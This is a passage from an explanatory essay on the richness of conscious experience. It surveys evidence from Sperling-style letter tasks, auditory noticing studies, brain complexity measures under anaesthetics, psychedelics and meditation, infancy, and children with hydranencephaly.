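| Rich experience | Nearly every letter, each with its own shape | Selects which letters to report |
| Sparse experience with a summary | A few clear letters and a general impression of rows of letters | Helps the person fill in one row |
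| Unconscious storage | Only the few letters that have reached the workspace | Makes stored letters conscious |

The last two accounts can be combined. Someone might experience a few letters and a general impression of the rest, while her brain stores the details of the rest unconsciously until the tone draws her attention to them.

There is some evidence that attention can make a stimulus conscious after it has gone. Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) showed people a faint striped patch on one side of a screen, then drew their attention to that side up to 0.4 seconds after the patch had disappeared. People were better at saying which way the stripes tilted, and also reported seeing the patch more clearly. Sperling's tone might work the same way. But Sergent's patches were so faint that people often missed them, while Sperling's letters were easy to see, so people may already have been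 conscious of the letters before the tone.

### Pseudo-letters and missing colours

Block's argument relies on people's impression that they saw all the letters. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) tested this impression by repeating Sperling's task and, on some trials, including pseudo-letters, distorted versions of real letters, in the rows that people didn't have to report. People still thought they had seen only real letters. De Gardelle and colleagues concluded that people had reconstructed whole letters from fragments and from what they expected to see.

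A supporter of rich experience can reply that people saw the odd shapes but didn't notice that they were odd. Proofreaders often look at a misspelled word, see every letter, and miss the mistake. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the supporter's own evidence. If people say they saw only letters when some of the shapes weren't letters, we can't rely much on their report that they saw all the letters.

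It is also unclear how many people would describe their experience as rich if they had better ways to describe it. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, the belief in rich experience has traditionally come from casual remarks by participants and researchers. When a later study let participants report seeing something only partly, they described their experience in Sperling's and Landman's tasks as partial and generic. These descriptions fit the sparse account better than Block's.

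Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson (2020) tested people in conditions closer to everyday vision. Participants wore virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes as they looked around real scenes, such as streets or rooms. At some point, the colour disappeared from everything except a circle around the spot where the person was looking. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, yet almost a third of the participants didn't notice the change. A separate group who deliberately attended to the edges of their vision also missed the loss of colour over a large part of the scene.

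Perhaps these people had never experienced much colour at the edges of their vision, so removing it made little difference to their experience. Or perhaps their brains filled in the missing colour, so that a grey hedge still looked green. Their experience would then have been inaccurate, but it may have been as rich as before. A vivid dream is also full of colour, and none of it comes from the eyes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take in little colour from the edge of a scene than that they experience little colour there.

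The participants may also have experienced the loss of colour without noticing it. People can fail to notice something and still have information about it. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes another experiment, in which people concentrating on a task denied having seen an unexpected object but could still pick out its location, colour and shape. They may have seen the object faintly and been reluctant to say so, or registered it unconsciously.

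### Asking better questions about richness

Zohar Bronfman, Noam Brezis, Hilla Jacobson and Marius Usher (2014) looked for signs of experience outside the focus of attention. They briefly showed people four rows of coloured letters and told them in advance which row to memorise. People could judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, and doing so didn't make them worse at remembering the letters. Bronfman and colleagues argued that people must have experienced the individual colours, even though they were attending to the letters and memorising them.

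The result doesn't require people to perceive each colour. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl (2016) objected that people might perceive only how varied the colours are. In the same way, someone outside a crowded restaurant can hear that many people are talking without hearing any one voice. But the experiment does suggest that the summary in the sparse account can include more than "there are some letters there".

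Tests with letters may also ask about too little. Someone who can't say whether a letter was an F or a P may still have seen its colour, its size and its distance from the next one. Liang Qianchen, Regan Gallagher and Naotsugu Tsuchiya (2022) designed the "massive report" method to deal with this. They briefly showed people a photograph, then asked whether a small patch of an image had been part of it. They never repeated a photograph or a patch, so nobody could prepare for particular questions. People were right more than 80% of the time.

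This suggests that people can rule out a huge number of other scenes after a single glance, but they needn't take in much detail to do so. Someone who has noticed only that the photograph shows a kitchen knows that a patch of sand or the tail of an aeroplane doesn't belong in it. When Qianchen and colleagues altered an object in the scene, people's ability to tell the original from the altered version depended on the object's size and whether it suited the scene, as we'd expect if they relied partly on a summary. Since people have to use what they saw to answer, the method measures how much they can access one piece at a time. It can show that experience is richer than Sperling's whole reports suggest, but not that people experience more than they can access.

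### Do people know when they are right?

We could also ask how well people know what they have seen. Someone who experiences a letter clearly should be confident when she gets it right and doubtful when she gets it wrong. If she relies on information she doesn't experience, she may often be right without knowing it.

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, showed 101 students a circle of letters for a quarter of a second. After a delay of either a quarter of a second or eight seconds, the students had to say where a particular letter had been and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The short delay tests iconic memory, and the long one tests working memory, where people hold on to a few things by attending to them. The next circle for that delay had one more letter after a right answer and one fewer after a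 wrong one, which kept the students right about half the time at both delays.

To see how Comay and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy, suppose a student can say only "sure" or "unsure". She is sure about 70% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that she was sure only of the right one is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The chance that she gave both the same rating is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Ties count half, so her score is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. A score of 0.5 means that her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

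The students could deal with more letters after the short delay, as Sperling would have expected. But their confidence followed their accuracy less closely, with a score about 0.03 lower in one analysis. Comay and colleagues take this as evidence that people are less conscious of what is in iconic memory than of what is in working memory, contrary to the rich account. They had also expected the students to be overconfident after the short delay, which would have helped explain why experience seems so rich, but the students were slightly less confident.

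The difference in scores is small, and the students' confidence still matched their accuracy better than chance after the short delay, so they were probably conscious of some of the information. Comay and colleagues also acknowledge that eight seconds gives people more time to think about what they saw, which could improve their judgements of their own accuracy. An earlier study by Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues, which didn't depend on different delays, gives their conclusion some support. Its participants also judged their own accuracy less well for iconic memory when they had to identify a shape, but about equally well for both kinds of memory when they only had to detect a change.

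Block could reply that people's knowledge of their own accuracy also leaves out some of what they experience. We can't rule this out, but if he can explain every sign that people lack an experience as a lack of access to it, no experiment of this kind could count against him.

### A sound noticed only when it stops

Sometimes we notice a fridge's hum only when it stops, and feel that we had been hearing it all along. Block's example of the pneumatic drill is similar. *Experiencing without knowing?* (Amir, Assaf and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment based on this everyday event.

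Participants heard a mixture of sounds, such as barking, a siren and a musical tone. Two thirds of the trials also included a faint, steady noise. Participants answered questions such as "Do you hear cats?" while the other sounds stopped one by one, until only the noise remained. They then said whether they could hear anything. Next, the noise stopped, and they said whether they had noticed a change. Finally, they heard two noises and chose the one that had been playing.

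| What the person reported | Share of trials with the noise |
|---|---|
| Heard the noise while it played | 67.7% |
| Denied hearing it, but noticed when it stopped | 12.3% |
| Noticed neither the noise nor its end | 20.0% |

These are averages for all 103 participants. For the main analysis, Amir and colleagues used the 40 who had denied hearing the noise but noticed its end on at least four trials. On those trials, they chose the correct noise about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they had heard the noise as it played, they were right about 82% of the time. So they knew something about what the noise had sounded like, even though they had said fairly confidently a moment earlier that they heard nothing.

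One objection is that people's brains had registered the noise unconsciously, so Amir and colleagues compared these trials with the ones on which people noticed nothing. In a second experiment, they played the noise for only 30 to 50 milliseconds to check whether people could recognise it just from hearing it end. They report that neither unconscious processing nor the ending can fully explain the result.

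These checks don't rule out that the silence drew attention to an unconscious trace of the noise and made it conscious for the first time, as Sperling's tone may do. There was no such moment on trials where people noticed nothing, so those trials can't show whether that moment makes a difference. The feeling of having heard the noise all along isn't good evidence either, because we would probably have it even if the noise became conscious only after it stopped.

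Some people may also have had access to the noise but not counted it as hearing something. It was very quiet, and most of the other sounds had been louder. In the first few trials with the noise, people more often denied hearing it and then noticed when it stopped than heard it from the start. After that, they usually heard it while it played. This suggests that they could have accessed the noise all along but had to learn to listen for it.

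### One type of consciousness or two

Liad Mudrik, one of the researchers who ran this experiment, later came to a different view. Mudrik and colleagues hold that every conscious state requires access, so they count the sound of the fridge as unconscious until the person gains access to it. On this view, a person can become conscious of a noise after it has stopped, but did not consciously hear it before.

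Mudrik and colleagues say this doesn't commit them to sparse experience. In their view, experience can't overflow access, but it can overflow report, because reporting something also requires remembering it and putting it into words. So if someone names four letters and insists that she saw all twelve, her failure to name the others doesn't prove her wrong. They recommend taking what people say about rich experience seriously and studying its structure, for example by asking which experiences seem similar. They add that a single glance may be the wrong thing to study, since ordinary experience develops over several glances.

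They also hope to reconcile theories that attribute consciousness to activity in sensory areas with theories that require information to reach the rest of the brain. They compare the two sides to rival theories of colour vision that turned out to describe different stages of the same process. Some evidence supports their view. When experimenters stop asking people to report what they see, activity at the front of the brain falls sharply, but most studies find that part of it still depends on what the person is seeing. This is a problem for the view that sensory activity is enough for consciousness, though the remaining activity could result from the experience rather than be part of it.

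In a 2026 reply, Phillips points out that Block's argument requires only that some experiences are unavailable for reasoning and report at the time. This is much weaker than claiming that those experiences couldn't possibly influence behaviour.

Both sides can agree that a participant could have reported the bottom row of letters if the tone had picked it, but they disagree about whether she experienced those letters before the tone. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* reports Morten Overgaard's view that overflow is possible in theory if access means attention or working memory, but that existing data don't demonstrate it and demonstrating it would be very hard. *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (Phillips, 2018) likewise describes the question as a severe puzzle for anyone who hopes to settle it by experiment.

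The experiments support a moderate view better than either extreme. People seem to experience more than the four letters they can name, because they also get a general impression of the other letters, including how varied their colours are. But nobody has shown that they experience each of those other letters in detail.

### From adults to simple systems

Even if Block is right, it doesn't follow that a simple system could have rich experience. All the people in these experiments were adults with a full range of human abilities. Sperling's participants had been reading for most of their lives and could identify any letter on the card. They lacked only the ability to hold on to all twelve at once. A creature that can't tell one letter from another couldn't report any row, whichever tone it heard.

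Block's form of overflow is therefore compatible with the functionalist limit on richness. A creature that can tell only hot from cold, light from dark and wet from dry might experience all three differences while using only one of them. That would be overflow, but its experience would still have only three elements. To have richer experience, it would have to experience differences it could never use, whereas Sperling's subjects could have used any of the letters if cued to report them.

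It would be better to compare people who differ in what they can do with the same picture. Suppose we briefly show a card of Georgian letters to someone who reads Georgian and to someone who has never seen the alphabet. The second person couldn't name any of the letters and would probably confuse many of them, but the card might still look just as full of shapes to her. If so, the richness of her experience wouldn't depend on knowing how to read Georgian. But her visual system can still recognise faces, judge distances and learn a new alphabet, and a simple system has nothing like it.

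## States in which thinking is reduced: meditation, psychedelics, ketamine and infancy

Drugs and meditation can reduce a person's ability to think or act for minutes or hours, and the person can often describe the experience afterwards. Infants have not yet acquired most adult abilities, and they can't describe their experiences. Because memories of these states are unreliable and sometimes missing, researchers also look for signs of experience in the brain. Two of their measures depend on how hard a pattern of brain activity is to compress.

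### Signal diversity

Signal diversity is how varied a recording of the brain's ordinary activity is. Researchers often measure it with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the kind of algorithm used to compress computer files.

Suppose a sensor records signals of strength 2, 7, 3, 1, 2, 8, 6, 3, 9 and 9. The average is 5, so writing 1 for values above the average and 0 for the rest gives 0100011011. The algorithm reads the digits from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as it differs from every earlier piece. The more pieces there are, the more diverse the signal.

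| Digits | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0100011011 | 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 | 6 |
| 0000000000 | 0, 00, 000, 0000 | 4 |

The gap widens in longer recordings. A string of 1,200 digits, about two seconds of data from one sensor, can have from about 50 to about 200 pieces. Researchers usually divide this count by the count they get after shuffling the digits, so a score near 1 means the signal is about as varied as a random one.

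The diversity of EEG signals falls when people lose consciousness under the anaesthetic propofol, according to *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (2015). But a series of coin tosses would also score high on signal diversity, close to 1, so a high score alone doesn't show that anything is having an experience.

### The perturbational complexity index

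The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, measures the complexity of the brain's response to a disturbance. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and record the electrical activity that follows. They repeat this a few hundred times and average the recordings, so activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out. Then they mark which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and measure how hard that pattern is to compress. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* (Scott and Carhart-Harris, 2019) mentions a comparison with hitting a bell and measuring the complexity of its reverberations.

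The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is high only when the brain's response to a magnetic pulse spreads to many areas and differs between them.

Researchers validated PCI on people whose state of consciousness seemed clear. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports values of 0.44 to 0.67 in people who were awake, 0.23 to 0.31 in people who had lost consciousness under the sedative midazolam, and 0.13 to 0.30 in people under propofol. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error.

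That is an impressive result, but the researchers relied on people's reports to decide who was unconscious. If someone dreamed under an anaesthetic and then forgot the dream, the researchers would have put her in the wrong group.

### Dreaming under ketamine

People made unresponsive by anaesthetics may still have experiences. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave 18 healthy volunteers one of three anaesthetics, with six people receiving each drug. All 18 stopped responding to their surroundings.

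| Drug | Response to the pulse | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI on the drug | What people reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Weak and local | 0.50 | 0.24 | No experience |
| Xenon | Strong and widespread, but uniform | 0.47 | 0.17 | No experience, though one person had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | Widespread and varied | 0.48 | 0.44 | Long, vivid dreams in all six cases |

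The lowest PCI on ketamine was 0.35, higher than any value on the other two drugs. The dreams were full of images and emotion and were unrelated to the laboratory. People described them a few minutes after recovering and confirmed their accounts an hour later. Four of the six also hallucinated as they woke, but they could distinguish the hallucinations from the longer dream that came before.

Ketamine seems to have removed behaviour while leaving experience rich, but it is less clear that it removed thinking. *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* includes a shortened report of one ketamine dream, in which the dreamer argued with acquaintances about an abstract problem on a futuristic vessel and concluded that all of the dreamer's earlier beliefs were wrong. Someone who can argue and change their mind, even in a dream, still has a lot of cognitive ability.

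Ketamine also seems to disrupt some of the processing that normally follows a sound. People who are awake and paying attention show a late brain response, called the P3b, to certain sounds. Propofol and ketamine both suppress it, and it can also be absent in people who are awake but not paying attention. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that the P3b reflects contact with the outside world or control of behaviour, while PCI reflects the capacity for experience.

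### Dreams with a low PCI

A later experiment makes a low PCI harder to interpret. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) woke 20 people who were still receiving propofol and immediately asked what they had experienced, because the drug impairs memory. The participants were so deeply sedated that the researchers had to call their names loudly and squeeze a shoulder muscle to rouse them.

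Of 52 attempted awakenings, 24 produced a report of some experience, five produced a report of no experience and 23 produced no usable answer. One participant recalled being "part of that wolf pack". Both brain measures were much lower than when people were awake, but neither differed significantly between awakenings with and without reports of experience. A newer version of PCI, which uses a different scale, averaged 54 in wakefulness, 22 before reports of experience and 27 before reports of none.

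With only five reports of no experience, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The PCI recordings also stopped a minute before each awakening, so a dream could have begun after them. Some people may have invented a dream while confused, although tests of their memory and tendency to invent answers gave little sign of this. It is therefore hard to say whether PCI can detect dreams under propofol. But so many people reported dreams that it is risky to treat a low PCI as proof that someone feels nothing.

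Sarasso and colleagues used deeper anaesthesia, so their participants on propofol may have had no experiences, though they may also have had some and forgotten them. In an unresponsive person, a high PCI is stronger evidence of consciousness than a low PCI is of unconsciousness.

### Psychedelics raise one measure but not the other

The anaesthetic studies compare wakefulness with states in which people might be less conscious, but psychedelics raise the possibility that some states involve more experience than ordinary wakefulness. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, analysed recordings of the brain's magnetic fields in people resting with their eyes open. Each person received either a psychedelic or ketamine and, on another occasion, a placebo. The ketamine dose was too low to cause unconsciousness.

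| Drug | Participants | Dose, injected into a vein | Share with higher signal diversity than on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 2 mg | 86% |
| LSD | 15 | 75 micrograms | 93% |
| Ketamine | 19 | 0.25 mg per kg of body weight, then a 40-minute infusion | 100% |

The percentages are for the measure that increased most consistently, which uses one location in the brain at a time and corrects for changes in the strength of the brain's rhythms. The average increase was statistically significant for LSD and ketamine but not for psilocybin, though the two people who showed no increase on psilocybin also gave the lowest ratings for the overall strength of their experience.

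Other researchers have found similar results. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* cites five studies in which psychedelics raised Lempel-Ziv complexity, one using magnetic recordings and four using electrical recordings. Results from brain scans that track blood flow are more mixed.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures the complexity of the brain's EEG response to a magnetic pulse, does not seem to rise with a low dose of ketamine. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020, *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*) gave ten volunteers a low dose and found that the diversity of their spontaneous EEG signals increased but their PCI didn't.

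Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, then tested psilocybin against a placebo in a larger group. They analysed data from 22 people, most of whom swallowed 15 or 20 mg. Psilocybin raised signal diversity when people closed their eyes but not when they kept them open. PCI was about the same as on placebo, wherever the researchers aimed the pulse. The drug had clearly worked, because people reported large changes in imagery, bliss, insight and their sense of their own bodies.

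### Richer experience and worse performance

People on psychedelics often find colours more vivid and see elaborate images with their eyes closed. They also have more trouble thinking. Participants in Ort and colleagues' study rated their thinking and self-control as more impaired on psilocybin than on placebo.

Performance on tasks suggests that people's reports of impaired thinking on psychedelics are at least partly accurate. In 2005, Olivia Carter and colleagues asked people to track several moving objects among identical ones. People did worse on psilocybin than on placebo, but their memory for locations was not significantly worse. So the drug may impair some abilities much more than others.

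Because of this mixture of gains and losses, Bayne and Carter deny that the psychedelic state is a higher level of consciousness than ordinary wakefulness. Their view is one of several that replace levels with multidimensional profiles. Hansen (2024), in *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, extends these profiles to changes over a lifetime.

Scott and Carhart-Harris say they are sympathetic to this view but value the simplicity of a single scale. They acknowledge that if a drug raised signal diversity in people with little awareness without making them more aware, it would cast doubt on the link between diversity and consciousness. They propose testing this by giving psilocybin to sedated volunteers and eventually to patients.

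Even if Bayne and Carter are right about levels, the mixed effects of psychedelics support the idea that richness of experience and cognitive ability can vary independently. Some aspects of experience apparently become richer while some abilities get worse. If richness depended on how well a person could track objects or control her attention, we would expect it to decline when those abilities did.

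But the abilities don't fall very far. At the doses in these experiments, people could follow instructions and answer questions about how they felt. Higher doses impair people more, but they also make it harder to carry out tests or get reliable reports.

### Richness or disorder

The claim that psychedelics make experience richer would be stronger if signal diversity measured richness. *The entropic brain today* compares a diverse signal to classical literature and a repetitive one to the speech of a language learner who repeats the few words she knows. It describes diversity as "potential information". The word "potential" matters because a page of letters typed at random is more diverse than a page of Tolstoy, but a reader learns much less from it.

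Some evidence supports the link between signal diversity and richness of experience. Schartner and colleagues found that people with a larger increase in signal diversity on psilocybin or ketamine tended to report a stronger experience overall. On ketamine, they also reported more vivid imagination. Without drugs, people have higher signal diversity with their eyes open than closed, as we would expect if seeing a room is a richer experience than seeing darkness. Ort and colleagues found that this difference disappeared on psilocybin, which often makes people see images with their eyes closed.

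However, the people with the largest increases in that study did not report the strongest visual effects. The difference between open and closed eyes also has a simpler explanation. Closing the eyes usually strengthens the alpha rhythm, a wave that repeats about ten times a second and makes the recording more repetitive when it is strong. Psilocybin weakens this rhythm. Schartner and colleagues corrected for changes in rhythms and still found higher diversity, so this can't explain their whole result. But the remaining increase could come from brain areas acting more independently and less predictably, without making experience any richer.

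Sleep gives a more direct test, because people can rate how varied and vivid their dreams were. Bajwa and colleagues describe a study of people woken from light sleep, which found no robust correlation between these ratings and the signal diversity of the recording made before waking.

Ort and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ because psilocybin makes the brain's ordinary activity more chaotic while leaving the interactions between its areas about as complex as before. Averaging over hundreds of pulses removes random activity from PCI, whereas signal diversity includes it, so disorder plausibly explains at least part of the rise in diversity.

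The experience may still be richer than usual. PCI is good for detecting whether someone is conscious, but nobody has shown that it tracks how much a conscious person experiences. A person presumably has a richer experience in a crowded market than in an empty room, but her PCI might be the same in both. For now, people's own descriptions are better evidence of richness under psychedelics than either measure.

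Signal diversity is almost useless for measuring how rich a very simple system's experience is. A radio tuned between stations produces a nearly random signal, so it would score higher than an awake human brain. If researchers found high signal diversity in a worm, they would still need another reason to think the worm had rich experience.

### Awareness with almost no content

Some meditators describe being fully awake but aware of almost nothing. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, uses such reports to look for the simplest form of consciousness. He hopes that studying it will reveal what all experiences have in common, as a physicist might study an object falling in a vacuum before adding air resistance.

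In Metzinger's working hypothesis, a minimal experience has no sense of self, no sense of time and no location in space. He lists six features for identifying it, including wakefulness and low complexity. A state doesn't need all six, because he treats the concept as a cluster whose members resemble one another to different degrees. He quotes the philosopher Walter Stace, who collected reports from mystics and remarked that one would expect a person with no mental content to fall asleep, but that mystics "unanimously assert" that they remained conscious.

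Metzinger suggests that these experiences do have content, namely the brain's representation of its own alertness. Alertness here means the general readiness of being awake, as opposed to attention to any particular thing. Normally we don't notice it because we are also aware of sights, sounds and thoughts, but it might be all that is left when those disappear.

If the reports are accurate, how awake a person is doesn't determine how rich their experience is. The meditators were awake with almost no content in their experience, and people on ketamine can have experiences full of people and places when they can't be woken. The meditators also describe their state as vivid, which supports the idea that an experience can be intense without being rich.

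The reports are hard to check. A person can't describe the state while she is in it, because deciding what to say would end it. She has to rely on memory, and it isn't obvious what she would remember of a state with no events in it. She might infer that she was conscious because she remembers being awake before and after. Meditators have also usually learned from their teachers what the state should be like, which could help them recognise it but could also shape what they say.

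According to Boly, studies of advanced meditators have found that activity falls across wide areas of the cortex and thalamus during the state she calls pure presence. Ort and colleagues also mention an expert whose response to magnetic pulses changed between meditative states, though this evidence comes from only one person.

Supporters of integrated information theory would welcome the fall in activity, because they think that silent neurons can contribute to experience. But some activity remains, and it could be enough to produce a simple experience, so other theories can explain the finding too.

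A simple creature might not be capable of the minimal experience these meditators have. They have usually trained for years to quieten their thoughts, and on Metzinger's hypothesis, their brains must still represent their own alertness. A worm might have no thoughts to quieten, but it might also have no way of representing how alert it is.

### Explaining experience and explaining ability

Boly uses pure presence, psychedelic states and dreams to argue that consciousness and cognition need different kinds of explanation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

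1. We explain a cognitive ability, such as memory, by describing how the brain turns inputs into outputs.
2. Such a description can be complete without saying why any experience goes with it, or why the experience is like this and not like something else.
3. So to explain experience, we have to start from the features of experience itself and ask what physical causes could account for them.

Functionalists would reject the second step because they think that once we have described everything a pain does, including its effects on other mental states, nothing about the pain remains to be explained. The third step leads straight to the method of integrated information theory, which Boly supports, but someone could accept that ordinary cognitive science leaves out experience and still prefer another way of explaining it.

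Even if she is right that experience and ability need separate explanations, they could still depend on each other. The explanation of how a heart pumps blood differs from the explanation of why it makes a sound, but a heart that stops pumping also stops making a sound. The need for two explanations is therefore weak evidence that a system could have a lot of experience and little ability.

Boly herself thinks that experience and cognitive capacity usually go together. She points out that in computer simulations, simple artificial creatures evolve highly integrated networks when their surroundings are complex and each connection uses resources, because such networks fit many functions into a few units. According to integrated information theory, these are also the networks that have experience. Evolution might therefore have produced consciousness as a by-product of selecting for efficient,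 capable brains.

This explanation gives some reason to doubt that simple animals experience much. An animal that needs only a few responses in a simple environment would be under less pressure to evolve an integrated network. On Boly's theory, a simple creature could have rich experience, but her account of evolution suggests that such creatures might be rare.

### What it is like to be a baby

A meditator or a person on LSD has adult abilities, even if she isn't using them, whereas an infant has yet to acquire most of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in *The Philosophical Baby* (2009) that infants may nevertheless be aware of more than adults. She compared adult attention to a spotlight, which shows one thing clearly and leaves the rest in the dark, and infant attention to a lantern, which lights up everything around it.

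Gopnik reasons that when adults concentrate on one thing, they become less aware of everything else. Infants are worse at concentrating and at ignoring distractions, so they may lose less of that awareness. She also compares infancy to visiting an unfamiliar city, where an adult notices details that residents ignore.

Some evidence from older children fits her proposal. Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky (2017) showed pairs of overlapping shapes to adults and to four- and five-year-olds, and told them to attend to the shape of one colour. Adults were better at noticing changes in that shape, but children were better at noticing changes in the other. So less control over attention can mean taking in more information that is irrelevant to the task.

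These children could talk, follow instructions and remember what they had seen, so they are a poor guide to newborns. The result also concerns information that the children could use, so it shows that young children have access to some things that adults miss, not that they experience more than they can access.

There is also evidence that infants take in less. Newborns have very blurred vision, which limits how much detail they can see. In 2003, Shannon Ross-Sheehy, Lisa Oakes and Steven Luck found that infants of about six months seemed to remember the colour of only one object over a short gap, while infants of ten months could remember three or four. As in Sperling's experiment, the infants could have experienced more than they remembered.

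Infants' brains also respond more slowly than adults'. When adults consciously see a picture, their brains produce a late response that is missing when they fail to see it. Sid Kouider and colleagues (2013) found a similar response to faces in infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months, but it came much later than in adults and was also weaker in the youngest group. This is some evidence that five-month-olds consciously see faces, but it doesn't suggest that they experience more in each moment than adults do. The evidence also depends on whether the late response marks experience rather than access to it.

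Less selective attention isn't enough to make experience richer. If we take the lens off a camera, light reaches the sensor from a wider area, but the picture becomes a blur. An infant's awareness could likewise be broader than an adult's but much less detailed, in which case neither would be richer overall.

If Gopnik is right, infants show that a person can have broad awareness before she can plan, speak or control her attention. Infants would be better evidence than adults in temporary states, because infants have never had these abilities. But an infant's brain already has billions of neurons and learns extremely quickly, unlike the brain of a simple animal that never learns anything.

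## Brain injury: experience after the loss of cortex or of its connections

Some children are born without most of the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which language, planning and most other complex abilities depend. In other people, surgeons have disconnected a large area of cortex from the rest of the brain. These losses are permanent, so they may be a better guide to beings with few abilities than the temporary effects of ketamine.

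### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing and fluid fills the space. According to StatPearls' *Hydranencephaly*, the destruction happens in the second trimester of pregnancy, usually because of damage to the blood supply, and spares the brainstem. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes children missing roughly 80% of the brain. A newborn with the condition may seem healthy, and doctors sometimes don't recognise it for months. The children later develop severe movement problems and often have seizures, but with good care some live for decades.

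Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Merker (2007) argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that this is a mistake. He read more than 26,000 emails between members of a support group for their families. He also spent a week at Disney World with five of the families and filmed their children, who were between ten months and five years old.

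Merker describes children who smile and laugh when pleased and cry or arch their backs when displeased. They respond differently to people they know, and prefer particular toys, tunes or videos. When a familiar adult plays with a child, the child's smile can turn into giggling and then great excitement. Some can use a switch to turn on a favourite toy, and look pleased when it works.

Merker attributes this behaviour to the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem that combines sight, hearing and touch. It connects to other deep structures involved in emotion and in choosing actions. He thinks consciousness exists to bring perception, emotion and possible actions together so that an animal can decide what to do, and that the cortex only adds information for that decision. This is a version of the argument that feeling depends on old parts of the brain, and these children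 provide the most direct test of it in humans.

### What caregivers reported

Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 caregivers of children with hydranencephaly. About 90 people answered each question.

| Question about the child | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% |
| Can hear? | 93% |
| Knows the immediate family? | 91% |
| Smiles? | 89% |
| Is aware of his or her surroundings? | 81% |
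| Understands what people say? | 38% |
| Expects regular events? | 37% |
| Reaches for objects? | 26% |
| Uses any words meaningfully? | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt? | 9% |

Asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", while two couldn't tell.

If the caregivers are right, these children have emotions and recognise people despite having far fewer abilities than most children their age. Almost every caregiver believed that the child felt pain, but very few had seen the child do anything about the place that hurt. The children may feel pain without being able to tell where it is, or they may know where it hurts but be unable to reach it, since many of them have severe difficulty moving.

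### Remnants of cortex

Most children with hydranencephaly have some cortex left, and it might produce whatever they feel. Merker replies that the surviving tissue is often damaged or disconnected, and that its location doesn't explain what the children can do. Some of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children usually hear well and see poorly. In the survey, only 31% of caregivers said without qualification that the child could see.

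This is good evidence that the children don't need cortex to respond to sounds. It is weaker evidence that they can feel without cortex, because the surviving tissue can include strips along the midline of the brain. Merker himself lists a midline region, around the cingulate gyrus, among the three areas of cortex that researchers most often link to consciousness. A child could therefore hear using her brainstem but still depend on her remaining cortex to feel.

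In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl whose case is a better test of this objection. After she died, he examined her brain and found no tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus didn't work. Yet she had smiled in a recognisably human way. Her smile can't have come from leftover cortex, but it might not have expressed any feeling.

### Expressions without feeling

The brainstem might produce smiles and cries by itself, much as it controls breathing, without the child feeling anything. Physiologists in the 1920s found that cats without a cortex hissed, clawed and arched their backs when someone touched them lightly. They called this "sham rage" because they doubted that the cats were really angry.

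Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that Merker's midbrain system is crucial for being awake, but distinguishes being awake from having experience. Although this distinction is fair, the children do more than stay awake. A reflex could explain why a child smiles at any voice. It would less easily explain why she smiles at her grandmother and goes still when a stranger speaks, or why she learns to use a switch. These abilities suggest that her emotional behaviour depends on what she has learned, though learning can happen without conscious experience.

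Merker also argues from absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares blankly and stops responding. One parent described such a lapse as "she is off talking with the angels". In the survey, 60% of caregivers reported episodes like this, and most of those asked found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker argue that because the child isn't asleep during the seizure, she can only be returning to consciousness. But she may only be returning to a state in which she responds to things. The seizures are therefore evidence of experience only for someone who already accepts the children's responses as evidence of it.

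*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a blog post, suggests looking at the children's sleep instead. If their sleep had distinct phases resembling REM sleep, when people dream most vividly, and non-REM sleep, this would be weak evidence that they have experiences. It would be weak because the brainstem controls much of REM sleep, including the eye movements, and could do so in a child who had no dreams.

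### What parents hope to see

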